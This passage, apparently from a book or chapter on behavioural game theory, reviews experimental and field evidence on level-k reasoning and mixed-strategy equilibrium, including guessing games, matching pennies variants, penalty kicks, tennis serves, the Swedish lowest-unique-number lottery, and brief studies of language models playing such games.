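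A model that fits players' choices well may not describe how they reason. Arad and Rubinstein describe a hide-and-seek game for which Crawford and Iriberri's best-fitting model of 2007 placed many players at levels 3 and 4. Penczynski later analysed the arguments that players gave in the same game and found that they had no common starting point and that few went more than two steps from their own. Arad and Rubinstein's own best-fitting model, with levels 0 to 3, treats about a third of the choices as random.

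If a person's level measured a stable ability, it should carry over from one game to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this and found no correlation between people's estimated levels in one family of games and their levels in another. An opponent who knew a player's level in one family could therefore predict little about that player's level in the other.

Some experiments provide better evidence by having each person play a series of guessing games with different targets and ranges. A level-2 player then makes a distinctive sequence of guesses, which is much harder to produce by accident than a single guess of 22. This helps identify the rule a person follows in guessing games, but not predict which rule they will follow in other kinds of games.

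A player may also guess high because he has a low opinion of the others' reasoning. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) ruled out this explanation by having only two people play the two-thirds contest. If they guess $a$ and $b$, the target is $(a+b)/3$. This is below the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ unless both guess 0, so the lower guess always wins. A player should therefore choose 0 whatever he thinks of his opponent. Only about 10 per cent of 132 students and about 37 per cent of 130 professionals who knew game theory did so. Most players in this experiment had failed to understand the game.

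### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

The same person may reason through more or fewer steps depending on the stakes and the opponent. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, assume that a player takes another step only if its value, which depends on the payoffs, outweighs the mental effort. He cannot act on more steps than he can reason through, but he will act on fewer if he expects his opponent to stop earlier.

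They tested the model with 120 students in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game in which both players get 10 extra tokens if they make the same request. This makes 11 the best response to 11, so the chain of best responses ends there instead of returning to 20. The bonus for requesting exactly one token less than the other player was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, and each token was worth five euro cents. The students played each treatment twice and learned their results only at the end.

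Raising the bonus lowered the average request by between 0.5 and 1.4 tokens, depending on the group and the treatment. Alaoui and Penta take this as evidence that people reason further when more is at stake. But a larger bonus can also change the choice of someone who does no extra thinking. Suppose a player thinks his opponent will request 20 with probability 10 per cent, and 19 and 18 with probability 13 per cent each. With a bonus of 20, he does better by requesting 19 than 18, because the lower request costs him a token and adds only 0.6 to his expected bonus. With a bonus of 80, the lower request adds 2.4, so he should switch to 18.

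Alaoui and Penta varied the students' beliefs about their opponent by telling them whether they faced someone from mathematics and science or from the humanities, or, in other sessions, someone with a high or a low score on a test of logical puzzles. Science students and high scorers requested 17.3 on average against their own group and 17.7 against the other group. They requested 18.0 when they knew that their humanities or low-scoring opponent had chosen his number against someone from his own group. The change from 17.3 to 18.0 is statistically clear, though less than one step. With the larger bonus there was no clear pattern.

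The humanities students and low scorers didn't respond noticeably to the change of opponent. They also made lower requests than the supposedly more sophisticated group, averaging about 15.6 with the larger bonus, close to the 15.5 expected from random requests. Requests of 17 and 18 were still the most common, so not everyone was guessing, but we can't tell from the average alone whether these students reasoned more deeply or guessed more often.

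People also change their guesses when they face a computer. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that more people chose 0 against language models than against other people in *p*-beauty contests, the general name for guessing games like Nagel's. Most of them said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0, and others expected the models to cooperate. Strong strategic reasoners were especially likely to choose 0 against the models. Some people who guess 22 against other people can therefore find the equilibrium but choose not to play it.

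Language models can take more steps of reasoning than most of these students when told how far the opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on four games. One was an altered 11–20 game in which requests ranged from 50 to 70 and undercutting by two earned the largest bonus. The models stayed accurate through ten levels, and their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best response. Accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices, which is closer to Holmes's problem. Zhang and Sarkar altered the games because models may have learned the published answers in training. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent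 Hypergames* (2025) likewise disguises the two-player guessing contest before comparing models with Grosskopf and Nagel's students and professionals. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model recalls a level suited to the type of game and keeps it throughout repeated play.

### Matching Pennies with one payoff changed

In 2001, Goeree and Holt published the experiment closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern's chase. Alaoui and Penta analyse it. The row player is in Moriarty's position and the column player is in Holmes's. The row player's payoff comes first.

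| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $x$, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Only the row player's prize $x$ changes between treatments. In equilibrium, his probabilities must keep the column player indifferent. Her payoffs never change, so he should choose Top half the time whatever $x$ is. She should choose Left with probability $40/x$ to keep him indifferent.

| $x$ | Top in equilibrium | Top observed | Left in equilibrium | Left observed |
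|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | under 10% | 91% | 80% |

With equal prizes, both groups split almost evenly between their options. When one prize was much larger, nearly all the row players chose the row that offered it, while the column players stayed fairly close to their equilibrium frequencies. If people played the chase the same way, nearly everyone in Moriarty's position with a special reason to catch Holmes at Dover would go there, and most people in Holmes's position would get off at Canterbury.

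Choosing Top was sensible for the row players at $x = 320$. Against the column players' actual choices, Top earned 84.8 on average and Bottom earned 73.6. Top's advantage depended on the 16 per cent of column players who chose Left, most of whom would have earned more by choosing Right. If fewer than 12.5 per cent had chosen Left, Bottom would have earned more on average than Top.

Level-k reasoning can explain much of this pattern. A level-1 row player expects the column player to choose at random and goes for the large prize, so a level-2 column player avoids the column that contains it. Alaoui and Penta fit a model with two types of player to the results for $x = 320$, then use it to predict the other treatments. For $x = 44$ it predicts 84 per cent Left, against 80 per cent observed. The only free parameter is the share of the less sophisticated type, but the prediction also depends on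 Alaoui and Penta's assumptions about the value of reasoning and where people start.

Goeree and Holt found a similar effect of payoffs in the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more pays the other a penalty. Repeated undercutting leads both players to 180 for any penalty above the smallest unit of a claim. About 80 per cent of players claimed close to 180 when the penalty was 180, but about the same share claimed close to 300 when it was 5. Alaoui and Penta think that the larger penalty gives people more reason to keep thinking. They acknowledge that level-1 players, who expect random claims, would do much the same, since their best response drops from 290 to 180 as the penalty rises.

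### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

A penalty kick in football resembles the chase, with the kicker as Holmes and the goalkeeper as Moriarty. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the keeper must choose a side before he can see where it is going. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected data on 1,417 kicks from professional matches for a 2003 paper. A kicker's natural side is the side he can kick to more easily. The table shows how often kickers scored.

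| | Keeper goes to the natural side | Keeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

We can work out the mixed equilibrium from these rates, as in the 1944 chase. In equilibrium, kickers would choose their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time, and they actually chose it 60.0 per cent. Keepers would go there 58.0 per cent of the time, and they actually went there 57.7 per cent. The two sides aren't equally good, so a habit of choosing both sides equally often would not produce these figures.

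Equilibrium also requires that a kicker score equally often on both sides and that nobody can predict his next kick from his earlier ones. Palacios-Huerta found that most of the individual kickers and keepers he tested met both conditions. In a 2002 paper, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had also found behaviour consistent with equilibrium in 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues.

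There are exceptions. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues reported in 2007 that keepers stayed in the centre for only about 6 per cent of 286 kicks, but saved a third of those, compared with about one in seven when they dived. If the difference is real, keepers should stay in the centre more often, but the higher save rate is based on only 18 kicks. Erman Misirlisoy and Patrick Haggard found in 2014 that after several kicks in a row to one side in a penalty shoot-out, keepers became more likely to dive to the other, which kickers could have exploited but didn't.

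In tennis, a server chooses between the receiver's left and right. In a 2001 paper, Mark Walker and John Wooders examined ten major professional matches. They divided each match by server and by the side of the court from which he served, which gave 40 groups of serves. The server's success rates to the left and right differed significantly in only one of the 40 groups, while chance alone would produce two on average. However, servers switched between left and right too often to be choosing at random, as people also do when asked to make up a series of coin tosses.

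Tests on single matches can miss large departures from equilibrium. If a server hits 60 serves to each side and wins 65 per cent of the points, his success rates on the two sides have to differ by about 17 percentage points before a standard test detects the difference. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's success rates were very close to equal, women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium.

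A server can equalise his success rates on serves to the left and right without following a chain of mutual predictions. If serves to the left have been winning more points, he can serve there a little more often until the receiver starts to cover that side. This resembles the regret-based rule for repeated games. The sports data therefore show how players' choices are distributed, but not how many steps they think ahead.

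### The Swedish lottery

In 2007 the Swedish state gambling company ran a daily lottery in which players chose whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The winner was the person who chose the lowest number that nobody else had chosen. A player would like to choose 1, but other players have the same reason to choose it, and the same problem applies to 2. In a 2011 paper, Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer studied the first 49 days of the lottery, which received an average of 53,783 entries a day.

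They compared the choices with an equilibrium in which the number of entries varies at random around its average $n$. If $y_k$ is the average number of people who choose $k$, every number in use has the same chance of winning when

$$e^{y_{k+1}} = e^{y_k} - y_k.$$

Adding up these equations, and using the fact that the $y_k$ must sum to $n$, gives $y_1 = \ln(n+1)$, or about 10.9. So about eleven people should choose 1 on an average day, even though they all lose if more than one person chooses it. The average number of people choosing each number falls slowly to about 10 at 2,500 and 8 at 5,000, and then drops to almost nothing at around 5,500.

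Probably few players worked this out. In the first week they chose very low and very high numbers too often and middle numbers too rarely, which a cognitive hierarchy model can partly explain. But over the seven weeks their choices moved towards the equilibrium. Östling and colleagues saw similar changes in a smaller laboratory version. Erik Mohlin, Östling and Wang later explained much of the movement by imitation, since players tended to choose numbers close to previous winning numbers.

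### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Part of the gap comes from comparing different tasks. Goeree and Holt's subjects saw an unfamiliar table once, while a professional footballer has faced much the same choice for years. When students play a mixed-strategy game many times, the results look more like the sports data. In an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987, 25 pairs each played a card game 105 times. In equilibrium each player chooses the joker 40 per cent of the time, and the two sides averaged about 36 and 43 per cent. As in tennis, though, individual players' choices depended too much on their earlier ones.

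Experience helps most clearly when people get useful feedback, as in the lottery and in Nagel's later rounds. Lindner and Sutter's players learned little from repeating the 11–20 game, so repetition alone isn't always enough. Higher stakes seem less important. Quadrupling the bonus in Barcelona moved the average by about a step, but requests were still far from 11, the game's only pure equilibrium. In tennis, players at the same tournament compete for the same prizes, so differences in stakes can't easily explain why higher-ranked players mix better.

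Selection could explain it, since predictable servers lose points and may never reach the top. But better players also tend to have more experience against strong opponents, and rankings can't separate the two effects. One test is to bring professionals into the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers came close to equilibrium in two card games, including O'Neill's, while students did not. Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that the footballers' frequencies changed between the first and second halves of the experiment, and that the students were closer to equilibrium in this respect. In the same year, Levitt, John List and David Reiley reported that professional footballers, poker players and bridge players all departed from equilibrium in such games. If selection had simply picked out people who are good at mixing, they should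 have mixed well in the card games too. They did not, which suggests that much of what professionals learn applies only to the game they know.
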